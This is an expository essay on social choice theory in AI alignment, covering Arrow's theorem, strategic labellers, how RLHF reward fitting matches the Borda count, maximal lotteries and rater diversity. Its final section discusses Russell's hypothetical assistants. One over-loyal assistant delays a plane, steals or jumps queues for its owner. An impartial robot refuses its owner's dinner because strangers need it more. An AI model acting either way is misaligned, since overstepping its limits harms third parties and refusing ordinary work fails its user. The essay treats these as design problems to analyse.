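Joan and Ruth prefer taking a side to giving both sides. Joan and Omar prefer giving both sides to declining. Omar and Ruth prefer declining to taking a side. The majority's preferences therefore form a circle, even though each rater's own ranking is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in 1785. Unlike the circle in Sen's liberty paradox, this one doesn't depend on giving anyone special rights.

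When majority preferences form a circle, whoever sets the order of the votes can determine the winner. Suppose the raters vote on two of the responses, and the winner then faces the third. If they start with "take a side" against "give both sides", the final winner is "decline". If they start with "give both sides" against "decline", it is "take a side". If they start with "take a side" against "decline", it is "give both sides".

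### Arrow's theorem

Arrow asked whether any rule for combining rankings could do better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives the conditions in their modern form:

- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule works for any rankings people might have.
- *Social ordering*: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a circle.
- *Unanimity*: if everyone prefers one option to another, the combined ranking does too.
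- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no person whose preferences always prevail, whatever everyone else wants.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: how the combined ranking orders two options depends only on how people rank those two.

Arrow proved that when there are more than two options, no rule meets all five conditions. Majority voting meets every one except social ordering.

The chatbot example shows why the conditions conflict. Suppose a rule gives Joan and Omar their way whenever they agree, as majority voting does. They both prefer "give both sides" to "decline", so the combined ranking puts "give both sides" above "decline". Wherever the ranking then places "take a side", one person prevails over the other two. If "take a side" ranks above "decline", Joan prevails over Omar and Ruth. If it doesn't, it must rank below "give both sides", so Omar prevails over Joan and Ruth.

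By independence, that person would win on the same pair of responses whatever anyone thought of the third. A few more steps of this kind extend the person's power to every pair, which makes them a dictator. For a larger population, the proof starts with the whole population, which gets its way by unanimity when everyone agrees. If it is split into two groups, one of them must have this power alone, by the same reasoning. Splitting that group in the same way, and repeating, eventually leaves one person with the power.

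### What the theorem leaves open

Arrow's theorem covers only rules that use rankings alone. If people's utilities are on a common scale, adding them up meets Arrow's other requirements: it avoids circles, respects unanimity, gives nobody the power to dictate, and compares two options using only people's utilities for those two. The theorem is therefore no objection to Harsanyi's weighted sum, although a designer still has to find the common scale. Setting the scale by range normalisation over the available options violates independence, because adding an incinerator to the list changed how Ann's and Ben's other options compared.

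Arrow's conditions also require the rule to work for any set of rankings, but people's actual rankings may be more orderly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of three bears choosing the temperature of a shared pot of porridge. Papa Bear likes it as hot as possible and Mama Bear as cold as possible. Baby Bear likes warm best, then hot, then cold. Warm beats both of the others by two votes to one, and hot beats cold, so there is no circle. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority voting never produces a circle if the number of voters is odd, the options lie along a line, and each voter likes options less the further they are to either side of that voter's favourite. The winner is the favourite of the median voter, who has as many voters on one side as on the other.

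Ruth's ranking doesn't fit this pattern. If the three responses run from "take a side" through "give both sides" to "decline", she prefers both ends to the middle. If she moved "give both sides" up to second place, it would beat each of the others. People's preferences about answer length probably fit Black's pattern, but there is less reason to expect their views on assisted dying to fit it.

Independence seems the easiest condition to give up. In the 2000 American presidential election, it would have required the group's ranking of Al Gore and George W. Bush not to depend on how voters placed them relative to another candidate, Ralph Nader. Rules that award points for each place in a ranking, such as the Borda count, use this information and always produce a ranking. But under these rules, adding a new option can reverse the order of two old ones.

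Other ways to avoid Arrow's theorem are less promising. One is to choose only the best option instead of producing a full ranking, but *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) notes that a similar theorem applies to rules that pick a single winner. Another is to keep strict preferences free of cycles but let ties be inconsistent, so that A can tie with B and B with C while A beats C. Gibbard showed that any such rule meeting Arrow's other conditions gives each member of some group a veto. If the group includes everybody, one dissenter can turn any majority's preference into a tie.

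### Does Arrow's theorem rule out aligning AI with many people?

Abhilash Mishra's *AI Alignment and Social Choice* applies Arrow's and Sen's theorems to language models trained on human feedback. Mishra infers from Arrow's theorem only that there is no unique voting rule for training a model democratically. Mishra's conclusion that "universal AI alignment" through human feedback is impossible rests on Sen's theorem.

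Arrow showed that every rule based on rankings fails at least one of his conditions, so a designer can decide which condition matters least. That decision can change the result, as an example from Mishra shows. In it, 30% of raters rank three answers 1-2-3, 45% rank them 2-3-1, and 25% rank them 3-1-2. If only first choices count, answer 2 wins with 45%. If the answer with the fewest first choices drops out and its supporters switch to their next choice, answer 1 wins with 55%. Mishra sensibly recommends that companies publish the rule they use.

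Training also differs from an election, and *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback) argues that the well-known results therefore don't apply directly. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) describe two differences in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. First, voters can rank every candidate, but labellers compare only a small sample of the answers a model might give, so the model has to generalise to answers, prompts and people missing from the data. Second, the outcome that matters is the trained model's behaviour, which can be poor even if the combined ranking was good.

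None of this makes alignment with many people easy, but the difficulty comes from their disagreements and would remain without Arrow's theorem.

### Gaining by misreporting

So far we have assumed that raters report their preferences truthfully. A rule is *strategy-proof* if nobody can get a result they prefer by misreporting their preferences. In the 1970s, Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that if a rule picks one winner from people's rankings, accepts any rankings, and allows any of at least three options to win, then either it is a dictatorship or someone can sometimes gain by misreporting.

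Joan can do this if the raters first vote between "take a side" and "give both sides", and the winner then faces "decline". If everyone votes honestly, "take a side" wins the first vote and loses the second, so Joan gets her last choice. If she instead pretends to prefer "give both sides", that response wins the first vote and then beats "decline" with her support and Omar's, so she gets her second choice.

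To lie safely, Joan has to know what the others want. If Ruth's favourite were "take a side", it would have won both votes, and Joan would have lost her own first choice by lying. The theorem shows that opportunities for useful lies exist, but not that they are common or easy to spot. A labeller working alone on unfamiliar prompts may rarely find one, but an organised group that wants a model to favour its politics has more to gain and can study how the model responds.

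When preferences fit Black's pattern, a rule can also remove the incentive to misreport them. Suppose the three bears' ideal temperatures are 40, 55 and 70 degrees, and the rule picks the median, 55. Papa Bear, who wants 70, gains nothing by claiming to want 100, because the median stays at 55. If the rule picked the average instead, his claim would raise the result from 55 to 65.

### Raters who try to steer a model

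*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) builds a training method on this property of the median. The paper assumes that each labeller's reward for an answer is a weighted sum of the answer's features, and that the goal is the highest average reward across labellers.

One of their examples shows how a labeller can exploit a method that maximises the average directly. The answers have two features, which we can call accuracy and warmth. One labeller cares only about accuracy and the other only about warmth, each with a weight of 1. Answer A scores ½ on both features, and answer B scores ¾ on accuracy and 0 on warmth. If both labellers are honest, A wins by a total of 1 to ¾. But if the labeller who cares about accuracy pretends to dislike warmth, with a weight of −1, the two weights on warmth cancel out and B wins by ¾ to ½. The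 dishonest labeller's true reward rises from ½ to ¾, and the other labeller's falls from ½ to 0.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that in the worst case a single strategic labeller can make the trained model almost worthless to the group by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody cares about. They also use the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to show that, with k labellers, any method that fully prevents such manipulation (an exactly strategy-proof method) can end up with only 1/k of the best achievable average reward, which is 2% for 50 labellers.

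They therefore settle for approximate protection against lying. They estimate each labeller's weights separately and take the median weight for each feature. Because the estimates are uncertain, they consider every set of medians that fits the data reasonably well and choose the model behaviour whose worst result across those sets is best. If three labellers put weights of 0, 1 and 1 on warmth, the median is 1, and the labeller at 0 cannot lower it by claiming −1 or −100. Estimation errors can still let a labeller gain by lying, but the guaranteed limit on that gain shrinks as labellers make more comparisons, and roughly halves when they make four times as many.

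The guarantee holds only if a model can vary each feature without affecting the others. Real answers often involve trade-offs, as A and B did, and then a labeller can again gain by exaggerating. Suppose three labellers put weights of 1, 0.5 and 2 on accuracy, and 0.2, 0.6 and 0.8 on warmth. The medians are 1 and 0.6, so A beats B by 0.8 to 0.75. The first labeller, whose weights are 1 and 0.2, prefers B and can change the result by claiming a weight of 2 on accuracy. That raises the median accuracy weight to 2, and B wins by 1.5 to 1.3.

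The method is also less sensitive than averaging to strong preferences held by a minority. If 51 labellers put no weight on avoiding slurs in answers and 49 put a weight of 10 on it, the average weight is 4.9 but the median is 0. The proof that the method approaches the best average reward relies on medians being close to averages, which they aren't here. The method also needs a lot of data. With ten times as many labellers, each would have to make about a hundred times as many comparisons to keep one part of the error bound from growing.

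### Letting a random person decide

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, set aside how to estimate preferences and ask which rules are exactly strategy-proof. They assume that each person's utility is a weighted sum of features. They summarise a model by its *impact*, the average effect of its choices on each feature, and show that a person's welfare is a weighted sum of these effects.

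In these terms, every strategy-proof rule works as if it gave each person a menu of impacts. Other people's reports determine what is on the menu, and the rule selects the option that person likes best. Lying doesn't help because it can't add anything to the menu. This describes what strategy-proof rules have in common without listing them, and Wojtowicz and colleagues note that an explicit list has long been an open problem. They do identify a large family of such rules, which decide between each pair of answers by a vote that records only which answer each person prefers, so exaggerating has no effect.

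Wojtowicz and colleagues' main example is *random dictatorship*, which draws one person at random and does what that person wants. A person's report matters only if the rule draws them, so they do best by telling the truth. A company wouldn't need to store a separate model for each person, because they prove that one model that varies its answers can reproduce the same average impact, exactly in most cases and as closely as desired in the rest.

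Random dictatorship ignores how strongly people feel. Suppose 99 people each prefer one answer by 1 unit, and one person prefers the other by 10,000. The rule chooses the majority's answer 99% of the time. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that there is no limit to how much welfare the rule can lose. The loss was limited in the four sets of real choices they examined, which concerned kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model answers. Even so, some of the 2,387 people who had rated language-model answers would have been better off with a model that chose answers at random than with either one that used random dictatorship or one that maximised total welfare.

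Random dictatorship can also miss good compromises. Suppose 49 people score answer X at 10 and Y at 0, another 49 do the reverse, and all 98 score a compromise, Z, at 9. Two others like Z best. Random dictatorship picks Z only 2% of the time, although the other 98 people would be almost as happy with it as with their favourite.

### Maximal lotteries

Choosing by lottery can also resolve circles without letting one person decide. A *maximal lottery* assigns probabilities to the options so that no single option or other lottery would beat it by majority vote on average. Halpern and colleagues describe this as a game in which two players each choose an answer. The winner's payoff is the majority margin, the share of people who prefer that answer minus the share who prefer the other. The maximal lottery is the strategy that never loses on average.

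For Joan, Omar and Ruth the game is rock, paper, scissors. Let s, b and d be the probabilities of taking a side, giving both sides and declining. All three majorities have the same margin, so:

- against "take a side", the lottery wins with "decline" and loses with "give both sides", so d must be at least b;
- against "give both sides", it wins with "take a side" and loses with "decline", so s must be at least d;
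- against "decline", it wins with "give both sides" and loses with "take a side", so b must be at least s.

All three conditions hold only if s = b = d = 1/3.

Mishra's example also contains a circle, with unequal margins. Answer 1 beats answer 2 by 55 to 45, answer 2 beats answer 3 by 75 to 25, and answer 3 beats answer 1 by 70 to 30, so the margins are 10, 50 and 40 points. In a three-way circle, the maximal lottery gives each answer a probability proportional to the margin between the other two, which here is 50% for answer 1, 40% for answer 2 and 10% for answer 3.

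| Rule | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most first choices | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Drop the least popular and transfer | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Random dictatorship | 30% | 45% | 25% |
| Maximal lottery | 50% | 40% | 10% |

When one option beats all the others, the maximal lottery chooses it with certainty. So it would always pick the compromise Z, which beats X and Y by 51 to 49. Likewise, if 51% of people prefer one of two answers, the other 49% never get the one they prefer. Maximal lotteries aren't strategy-proof either. If Joan likes "give both sides" almost as much as "take a side", she can gain by ranking "give both sides" first, because it then beats both other responses and the lottery picks it every time.

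*Nash learning from human feedback* uses the same idea to train language models. Ordinary training gives each answer a score, and scores cannot represent circular preferences. Nash learning instead uses a model that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. The goal is a system whose answers win at least half the time against any rival's. In practice, the system trains against versions of itself. For a single prompt with a fixed list of answers, the result is the maximal lottery, although engineers usually add a penalty that keeps the system close to its starting point. Halpern and colleagues report that Nash learning has essentially the best worst-case guarantee on welfare among methods that use only anonymous comparisons.

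Exact copies of an answer don't disturb a maximal lottery, but near-copies can, however small the differences. A majority margin depends on how many people prefer each wording, not on how strongly they prefer it, so a trivial improvement that everyone notices produces the largest possible margin.

### Should a chatbot's answer depend on chance?

A lottery treats Joan, Omar and Ruth alike, and it takes power away from whoever would have arranged the votes. It also lets a model express more than one view over many conversations. Halpern and colleagues warn that ordinary training can concentrate a model on a few highly rated answers and amplify majority views, whereas sampling from a mixture keeps some variety. Variety is especially useful in creative work, where nobody is harmed if two people who ask for a poem about autumn get different styles.

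Random dictatorship works badly for factual questions. If 10% of raters believe that a vaccine causes autism, about 10% of users would get that answer. A maximal lottery would avoid this if most raters knew the claim was false, but only because it follows the majority, which is sometimes wrong.

A random draw is harder to defend on contested moral questions. Two people who ask the same chatbot about assisted dying might get an argument and a refusal only because of the draw. Many would find that arbitrary, even if they accept a coin toss for a single dose of medicine, because only one patient can receive the medicine, while a chatbot could treat both users the same way. Users could also get around the draw by asking again. If each response is equally likely, someone who wants the chatbot to take a side has about an 80% chance of getting that response at least once in four attempts. And whichever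 response comes up for Joan, Omar and Ruth, two of them would prefer another.

Consistency probably matters more than an even chance here, but a designer who wants it has to choose one response for everybody. Always giving both sides would give Omar his first choice, even if it looks neutral, while Joan and Ruth would both rather the chatbot took a side.

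## What does training on human feedback do when raters disagree?

A company that trains a chatbot on human feedback asks many raters to compare answers, fits a single reward model to all their comparisons, and trains the chatbot to produce answers that score well. When the raters disagree, fitting one model combines their preferences, though the company seldom sets out to choose a rule for doing so. In the simplest case, the result follows a voting rule from the eighteenth century.

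### One score for everybody

The usual method assumes that a rater who compares answers y and z picks y with probability

P(y over z) = σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)).

Here r is the reward, and the equation is the *Bradley–Terry model*. It has the same form as the equation for the mother's choice between shoes and a coat, with rewards in place of utilities. Engineers look for the rewards that make the recorded choices most likely, which means minimising the *Bradley–Terry loss*:

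L = Σ log(1 + exp(−[r(chosen) − r(rejected)])).

The sum covers every comparison in the data. A comparison adds a lot to it if the rejected answer has a much higher reward than the chosen one.

The formula doesn't record who made each choice. Suppose 60 of 100 raters always prefer a blunt answer and 40 always prefer a gentle one. The best fit scores the blunt answer higher by ln(60/40), or 0.41. The fit would be the same if all 100 raters found the blunt answer slightly better but each picked the gentle one by mistake 40% of the time. The model therefore treats the consistent preference of 40 people as noise. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) describe the result as the utility function of a "mythical" user whose choices best explain everyone's.

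Engineers then train the chatbot to earn high rewards, with a penalty for drifting far from its original behaviour. If this training works perfectly, Halpern and colleagues note, the result is

new frequency of y ∝ old frequency of y × exp(k · r(y)),

where a larger k means a weaker penalty. Suppose the chatbot originally gave the blunt and gentle answers equally often. At k = 10, the lead of 0.41 makes the blunt answer about 58 times as common as the gentle one, so a 60–40 split among raters becomes a 98–2 split in what users see.

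### Why the scores follow the Borda count

To find out which voting rule this is, suppose the reward model can give each answer any score at all, and raters compare every pair equally often. At the best fit, a small change in r(y) must leave the loss unchanged. Setting the derivative to zero gives, for each answer y,

Σ σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ (share of raters who prefer y to z).

Both sums run over all answers z, and comparing y with itself counts as ½ on each side. The right side is y's *Borda score*, which measures how often y wins. The left side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every answer, so an answer with a higher Borda score always gets a higher reward. Halpern and colleagues trace this equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo's work on tournaments, and *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) applied the result to human feedback.

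The Borda count gives an answer one point each time a rater ranks it above another. Suppose three raters rank three answers A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. Then A gets 6 points, B gets 7 and C gets 2, so the reward model scores B highest, although A beats B by 3 to 2. The fitted rewards are about 1.24 for A, 1.55 for B and 0 for C, and they misstate every comparison:

| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first | Fitted model's prediction |
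|---|---|---|
| A or B | 60% | 42% |
| A or C | 60% | 78% |
| B or C | 100% | 82% |

Only the totals match. A's percentages add up to 120 in both columns, as the equation requires.

One argument for B is that nobody ranks it last. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favours answers that many people find acceptable over answers that some people strongly support and others strongly oppose. Critics think this rewards bland answers.

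### How a near copy can change the winner

Now suppose that C is just B with a clumsy last sentence. Without C, the raters would have chosen A by 3 to 2. Adding C changed nobody's mind about A and B, but it gave B five points, because all five raters prefer B to C, and gave A only three. B therefore wins by 7 to 6. Arrow's theorem leads us to expect a failure of independence like this somewhere, and it is a particular problem when training chatbots. The candidate answers usually come from a language model, which tends to produce many versions of the same few answers, and the number of versions of each that raters see depends largely on chance.

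*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) proposes giving less weight to answers that closely resemble other candidates. Each answer's weight is the share of all possible answers closer to it than to any other candidate, and each comparison counts in proportion to the product of its two answers' weights.

Suppose six raters rank three answers A, B, D from best to worst, three rank them B, D, A, and one ranks them D, A, B. If an answer gets a point each time a rater ranks it above another answer, A beats B by 13 points to 12. If someone adds a paraphrase of D, and the raters split evenly between the two versions, B wins by 21 to 19, because nine raters prefer B to each version of D and only six prefer A. Giving each version of D half weight restores the original scores, so A wins again.

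The repair wouldn't make A win in the first example. If B and C each had half weight, and comparing an answer with itself counted as a tie, B would still lead A by 5.75 to 5.5. The proof that the repair works assumes that a small change to an answer changes the raters' split only slightly, but here one clumsy sentence turned an even split into a unanimous preference. The method also needs a measure of distance between answers. If that measure treats "take this with food" and "don't take this with food" as near copies because they share most of their words, the weighting will do harm.

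Many developers avoid the problem more crudely, by replacing the raters' split on each pair with the majority's choice before they fit the model. The rewards then rank answers by how many others each one beats in a majority vote, a rule that voting theorists call *Copeland's rule*. A beats both B and C by 3 to 2, so it comes first whether or not C is included. However, this method treats a 51–49 split the same as a unanimous vote.

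### What comparisons hide

Suppose each rater's utility for an answer lies between 0 and 1, which is already a kind of normalisation, and raters pick y over z with probability σ(β[u(y) − u(z)]). At β = 5, someone who finds one answer perfect and the other worthless picks the better one 99.3% of the time. Now let 10% of raters value answer Y at 1 and answer X at 0, while the other 90% value X at 0.044 and Y at 0. The majority cares so little that it picks Y 44.5% of the time. Y's share of all choices is

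0.1 × 0.993 + 0.9 × 0.445 = 0.50.

The data show a tie, but Y's average utility is 0.10 and X's is 0.04. If we swap the names, so that the intense minority favours X, the data look the same. So one comparison from each rater can't reveal which answer is better on average, however many raters the company hires.

Ordinary training also gives people with stronger preferences less influence per unit of preference. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) shows that, when answer features are normally distributed, the fitted reward is an average of users' own rewards, weighted by how variable each user's choices are. Someone who picks the same side 99% of the time therefore gets hardly any weight.

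Gölz and colleagues measure the damage by *distortion*, the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a method actually delivers, in the worst case. If each rater makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

This bound is 2.53 at β = 5 and approaches β/2 as β grows. The proof uses a population like the one above, but with many answers. A small minority loves one answer, the majority slightly prefers all the others, and every pair ties, so a method can only guess which answer the minority loves. The bound rises with β because raters then make fewer mistakes, and mistakes help show how strong a preference is. People make more of them when two answers are close in value to them, so a rater who never makes mistakes reveals only which answer they prefer, not by how much.

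Nash learning reaches this lower limit. For ordinary reward training without the drift penalty, Gölz and colleagues proved that the worst case is at least about β when β is large, and at most the square of that limit. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) reduced the upper bound to twice the limit, or 5.07 at β = 5, for raters who supply full rankings. It also proved the same bound for Copeland's rule, so taking majority verdicts first does not weaken the guarantee.

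The drift penalty can make things much worse. Suppose 97.5% of raters value three answers at 0.2, 0 and 1, the other 2.5% value them at 0, 1 and 0, and nearly every comparison involves the third answer. At β = 5, the first answer wins 3.0% of its comparisons with the third and the second wins 3.1%, so the second gets a higher reward than the first. The third answer is the best, but if the original chatbot almost never gives it, the penalty keeps it rare. Training then favors the second answer, with an average utility of 0.025, over the first, with 0.195. Gölz and colleagues prove that losses of this kind can grow exponentially with β. They leave open how large the losses can be when raters compare answers about as often as the chatbot produces them, a condition this example doesn't meet.

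Losses in practice may be far smaller than these worst cases. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) used people's ratings of four coffees, simulated one comparison per person for training, and checked the results against held-out ratings. Under Nash learning, the worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.28. A method that could serve different coffees to different groups reduced this to 1.08. However, choosing among four coffees is easier than choosing among all possible replies to a question.

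### Asking each rater more than once

An evaluator may care about how evenly satisfaction is spread as well as its average. Suppose one answer gives every rater a utility of 2, and another gives half the raters 3 and the other half 1. The averages are equal, but an egalitarian would choose the first answer. Multiplying utilities instead of averaging them also favors the first, because two raters with 2 each have a product of 4, while one with 3 and one with 1 have a product of 3.

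One comparison per rater can't support such aims. About half the raters will pick each answer if everybody is indifferent, but also if half strongly favour one answer and half the other. Showing raters the same pair again separates these cases, because indifferent raters will repeat their choice only half the time, while committed raters will nearly always repeat it. Halpern and colleagues report that two groups of researchers found two comparisons per rater to be enough to recover the whole distribution of preferences, which would let a designer pursue any welfare objective. These results assume, among other conditions, that each rater's reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features.

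Without such assumptions, asking each rater twice may not be enough even to tell which option is better on average. In the example where 10% of raters have an intense preference, asking everyone to compare X and Y twice gives the same data whether that minority loves X or Y. Asking a third time would help, because 17.7% of raters would pick Y all three times if the minority loves Y, but only 15.4% would if it loves X. However, *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) constructs two populations that have opposite average preferences but produce the same data for a given number of repeats.

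Asking more questions is useful only if the company records who answered them. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that a broad class of statistical methods can't estimate how much raters differ in the strength of their preferences without information about the raters. A company loses this information if it pools its comparisons and deletes the raters' identifiers.

### Ranking the unanimous favourite lower

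A reward model that can give every answer its own score, as assumed so far, always respects unanimity, because an answer that everyone prefers to another has a higher Borda score. Real reward models must also score answers that no rater has seen, so they calculate rewards from an answer's features. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved that such a model can violate unanimity when the reward is a weighted sum of features.

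In a small example based on their proof, 60% of raters value detail and warmth equally, while the other 40% care only about brevity and so dislike detail.

| Answer | Detail | Warmth | Value to the 60% | Value to the 40% | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 4 | −3 | 0.81 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 0.54 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.27 |
| D | 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.1 | −0.9 | 0.24 |

Suppose nearly all the comparisons are among A, B and C. Raters split 60–40 on each pair, so the best-fitting rewards are evenly spaced. Their levels of detail are also evenly spaced, so the model fits best with a weight of 0.27 on detail and none on warmth. D is slightly shorter and warmer than C, and every rater prefers D to C, but the model gives C the higher reward. Ge and colleagues show that this can happen even when raters compare all pairs equally often, and with any of a wide class of loss functions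 that includes Bradley–Terry.

A more flexible model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) proves that unanimity can still fail when rewards are polynomials of any fixed degree, or are computed by a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width and suitable limits on its parameters. The networks that companies use are far larger, and the proofs don't show how often failures occur in them.

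A more flexible reward model can also run into circular preferences. The majority preferences of Joan, Omar and Ruth about assisted dying formed a circle, with each majority two to one. To fit any one of those majorities, a reward model needs a gap of ln 2, or 0.69, between the scores of the two responses. But the gaps between three scores must add up to zero around the circle, and these would add up to 2.08, so the best the model can do is give all three responses the same score. The circle would not arise for a model too crude to tell two of the responses apart. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, show that richer features reduce the error from overlooking differences between responses but can increase the error from circles. On three real preference datasets, the total error was often lowest with features of intermediate richness.

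Researchers have tried to enforce unanimity. Ge and colleagues build a ranking from the top down. They try the answers that win the most majority contests first, and place an answer only if the ranking still fits some weighted sum of features and contradicts no unanimous preference. This guarantees unanimity, provided each rater's own ranking comes from such a weighted sum. Hollender and Kraiczy keep ordinary training but change the data. Unanimity holds for weighted sums if the comparisons cover every direction in feature space equally and the differences between compared answers all have the same length. Real data never meet these conditions, though engineers could reweight them to come closer.

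Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, add the smallest corrections to the answers' rewards that satisfy every unanimous preference and as many majority preferences as possible, given that majority preferences can form cycles. The corrections exist only for answers in the data, so a chatbot's new answers get the uncorrected reward. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore also train the uncorrected reward to make fewer errors. On one real dataset, it violated 16% fewer unanimous and majority preferences than an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit, so most of the violations remained.

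### Who the raters are

Raters' disagreements often follow a pattern. If they were just noise, pooling would do little harm. In *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to guess a person's country from their answers to an international survey of values, using 500 people, 100 from each of five countries. It was right 89% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing, a gap that random slips in people's answers could not produce.

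The survey asked about life in general, and there is less data on what people around the world want from chatbots. PRISM, a 2024 dataset of people's preferences among chatbot answers, covers 75 countries, but Agarwal and colleagues report that more than 40% of its participants came from the United States and Britain. Community Alignment, a newer dataset, has 3,500 raters in five countries. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), which introduced it, also surveyed 15,000 people in those countries and tested 21 language models on the same prompts. The responses shown to people in this survey were written to differ on broad cultural values, which matters because raters can't reveal a disagreement if all the answers they see take the same side.

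When raters disagree, the mix of raters can determine which answer training favors. Suppose 70% of American and British raters prefer one answer to another, but only 40% of other raters do. If Americans and Britons make up 40% of the raters, a 52% majority prefers that answer. If they made up 5%, roughly their share of the world's population, only 41.5% of raters would prefer it.

Agarwal and colleagues try to represent more people without hiring more raters. They used language models to turn the survey answers of 2,000 people in 20 countries into about 500,000 preferences between invented chatbot answers. The resulting dataset covers countries that others miss, but its preferences are a language model's predictions of what each person would choose, so they can't show how much people really disagree about chatbots.

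### Judging by a standard

One objection to treating rater disagreement as a problem of combining preferences is that raters are often judging by a standard, as a labeller does when marking an answer as harmful. Hollender and Kraiczy note that Anthropic had raters judge answers against explicit principles of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. To test their models, Agarwal and colleagues asked 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan which response was more typical of their country's values. A person can answer that correctly while disliking the response they choose.

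If raters are applying a shared standard, it makes sense to treat disagreement as noise. When five independent raters each judge correctly 70% of the time, the majority is correct 84% of the time. Ge and colleagues accept that the Bradley–Terry approach suits questions with a common true answer. The bounds on distortion also matter much less in this case, since they concern the raters' own utilities. Unanimity still matters, because it is the strongest evidence available that one answer meets the standard better.

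Raters can interpret the same standard differently. One may think a frank answer about drug doses is harmful because it could help an addict use drugs, while another thinks withholding it is harmful because the addict will guess the dose. Hiring more raters won't remove that disagreement, and a model trained on their pooled ratings will treat the smaller group's interpretation as a mistake. A company could check whether a disagreement comes from carelessness or interpretation by asking the same raters again, since careless mistakes vary between occasions while interpretations mostly stay the same. It could also let raters say that neither answer is better. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) points out that when raters have to choose, disagreement may come from lasting differences between them, from indecision that the forced choice hides, or from both.

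Even if all raters read the principles alike, the principles can conflict, as helpfulness and harmlessness do over the drug doses. Hollender and Kraiczy suggest treating each principle as a voter. Three principles agree unanimously more often than thousands of people do, so it is more worrying if a reward model can overrule a unanimous vote. It could then prefer an answer that is both less helpful and more toxic. Whoever writes the principles also chooses the voters and how much each one counts, and the raters' comparisons don't show whether the chatbot's users would have chosen the same principles and weights.

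## Can a system serve many people without one combined objective?

Everyone could have a separate assistant that works only for them, much as the two sides in a court case each have their own lawyer. No designer would then have to combine different people's preferences. Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues recommend assistants of this kind in *AI loyalty* (2020). They worry mainly about companies' influence, since an assistant that searches for products may favour whatever earns its maker the most. They want an assistant to have the same duties to its user as a doctor has to a patient, and they think it could be more loyal than a doctor because it has no salary or pride to protect. But removing the company's interests from the objective doesn't settle how much an assistant may disadvantage other people to help its user.

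### The delayed plane and the missing dinner

Aguirre and colleagues retell Russell's example of an overly loyal assistant. A man has accidentally agreed to two dinners on the same evening, one with his wife for their twentieth anniversary and one with the secretary-general. His assistant solves the problem by delaying the secretary-general's plane.

In his review *Russell's Human Compatible*, the economist Robin Hanson quotes Russell's passage about Robbie, a robot that cares only about its owner, Harriet. Robbie might steal from online bank accounts to enrich her. Making Harriet liable would only give Robbie a reason to steal undetectably. Even if the law could prevent crimes, Robbie would push into queues and find countless legal ways to benefit her at others' expense. Russell thinks people seldom do this, either because they understand the moral principles behind the rules or because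 they aren't ingenious enough to find the loopholes.

An impartial robot has the opposite fault. In *3 principles for creating safer AI*, Russell imagines a man who comes home after a hard day and asks his robot to make dinner. The robot replies that other people need its help more urgently. His slides call this the "Somalia problem". In the book, he argues that nobody would buy such a robot, so it would help neither its owner nor the strangers.

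Russell suggests giving Robbie some loyalty to Harriet, perhaps in proportion to what she paid. Suppose Robbie counts Harriet's good k times and everyone else's once. Dinner is worth 1 to Harriet, and the same hour of work would be worth 50 to a starving stranger, so Robbie stays to cook only if k is above 50. At that weight, Robbie would also take something worth 40 to another stranger to give Harriet a benefit worth 1. No value of k makes Robbie cook the dinner and leave the stranger's property alone. Hanson objects more generally that any extra weight on Harriet could lead Robbie to steal for her.

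A reader of the review proposed treating harm differently from a failure to help. Robbie could maximise

Harriet's gain − m × (losses that Robbie causes to others),

with no credit for helping strangers. If m is 1, dinner scores 1 and the theft scores 1 − 40 = −39, so Robbie cooks and doesn't steal. However, this formula needs a rule about which losses count. Suppose a clinic has one appointment left today, and Robbie books it for Harriet a second before another patient tries. That patient is worse off than if Robbie had done nothing, yet Harriet hasn't wronged anyone by asking first. If such losses count, Robbie will be useless wherever people compete for anything. If they don't count because the clinic's rules allow the booking, every loophole in those rules is open to Robbie too. The designer has to decide what each person is entitled to, and the strength of their preferences won't settle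 that.

Hanson thinks Russell overlooks what happens when nearly everyone has a robot. He expects other people's robots to watch for cheating and band together to discourage it, so smart robot servants would cause no more trouble than smart human ones. This is a fair answer to theft and queue-jumping, at least for people whose robots are as good as their neighbours', but a weaker one to competition within the rules. If a clinic releases ten appointments at midnight and thirty assistants immediately try to book one each, none has cheated, but the appointments go to the patients with the fastest assistants rather than to the sickest.

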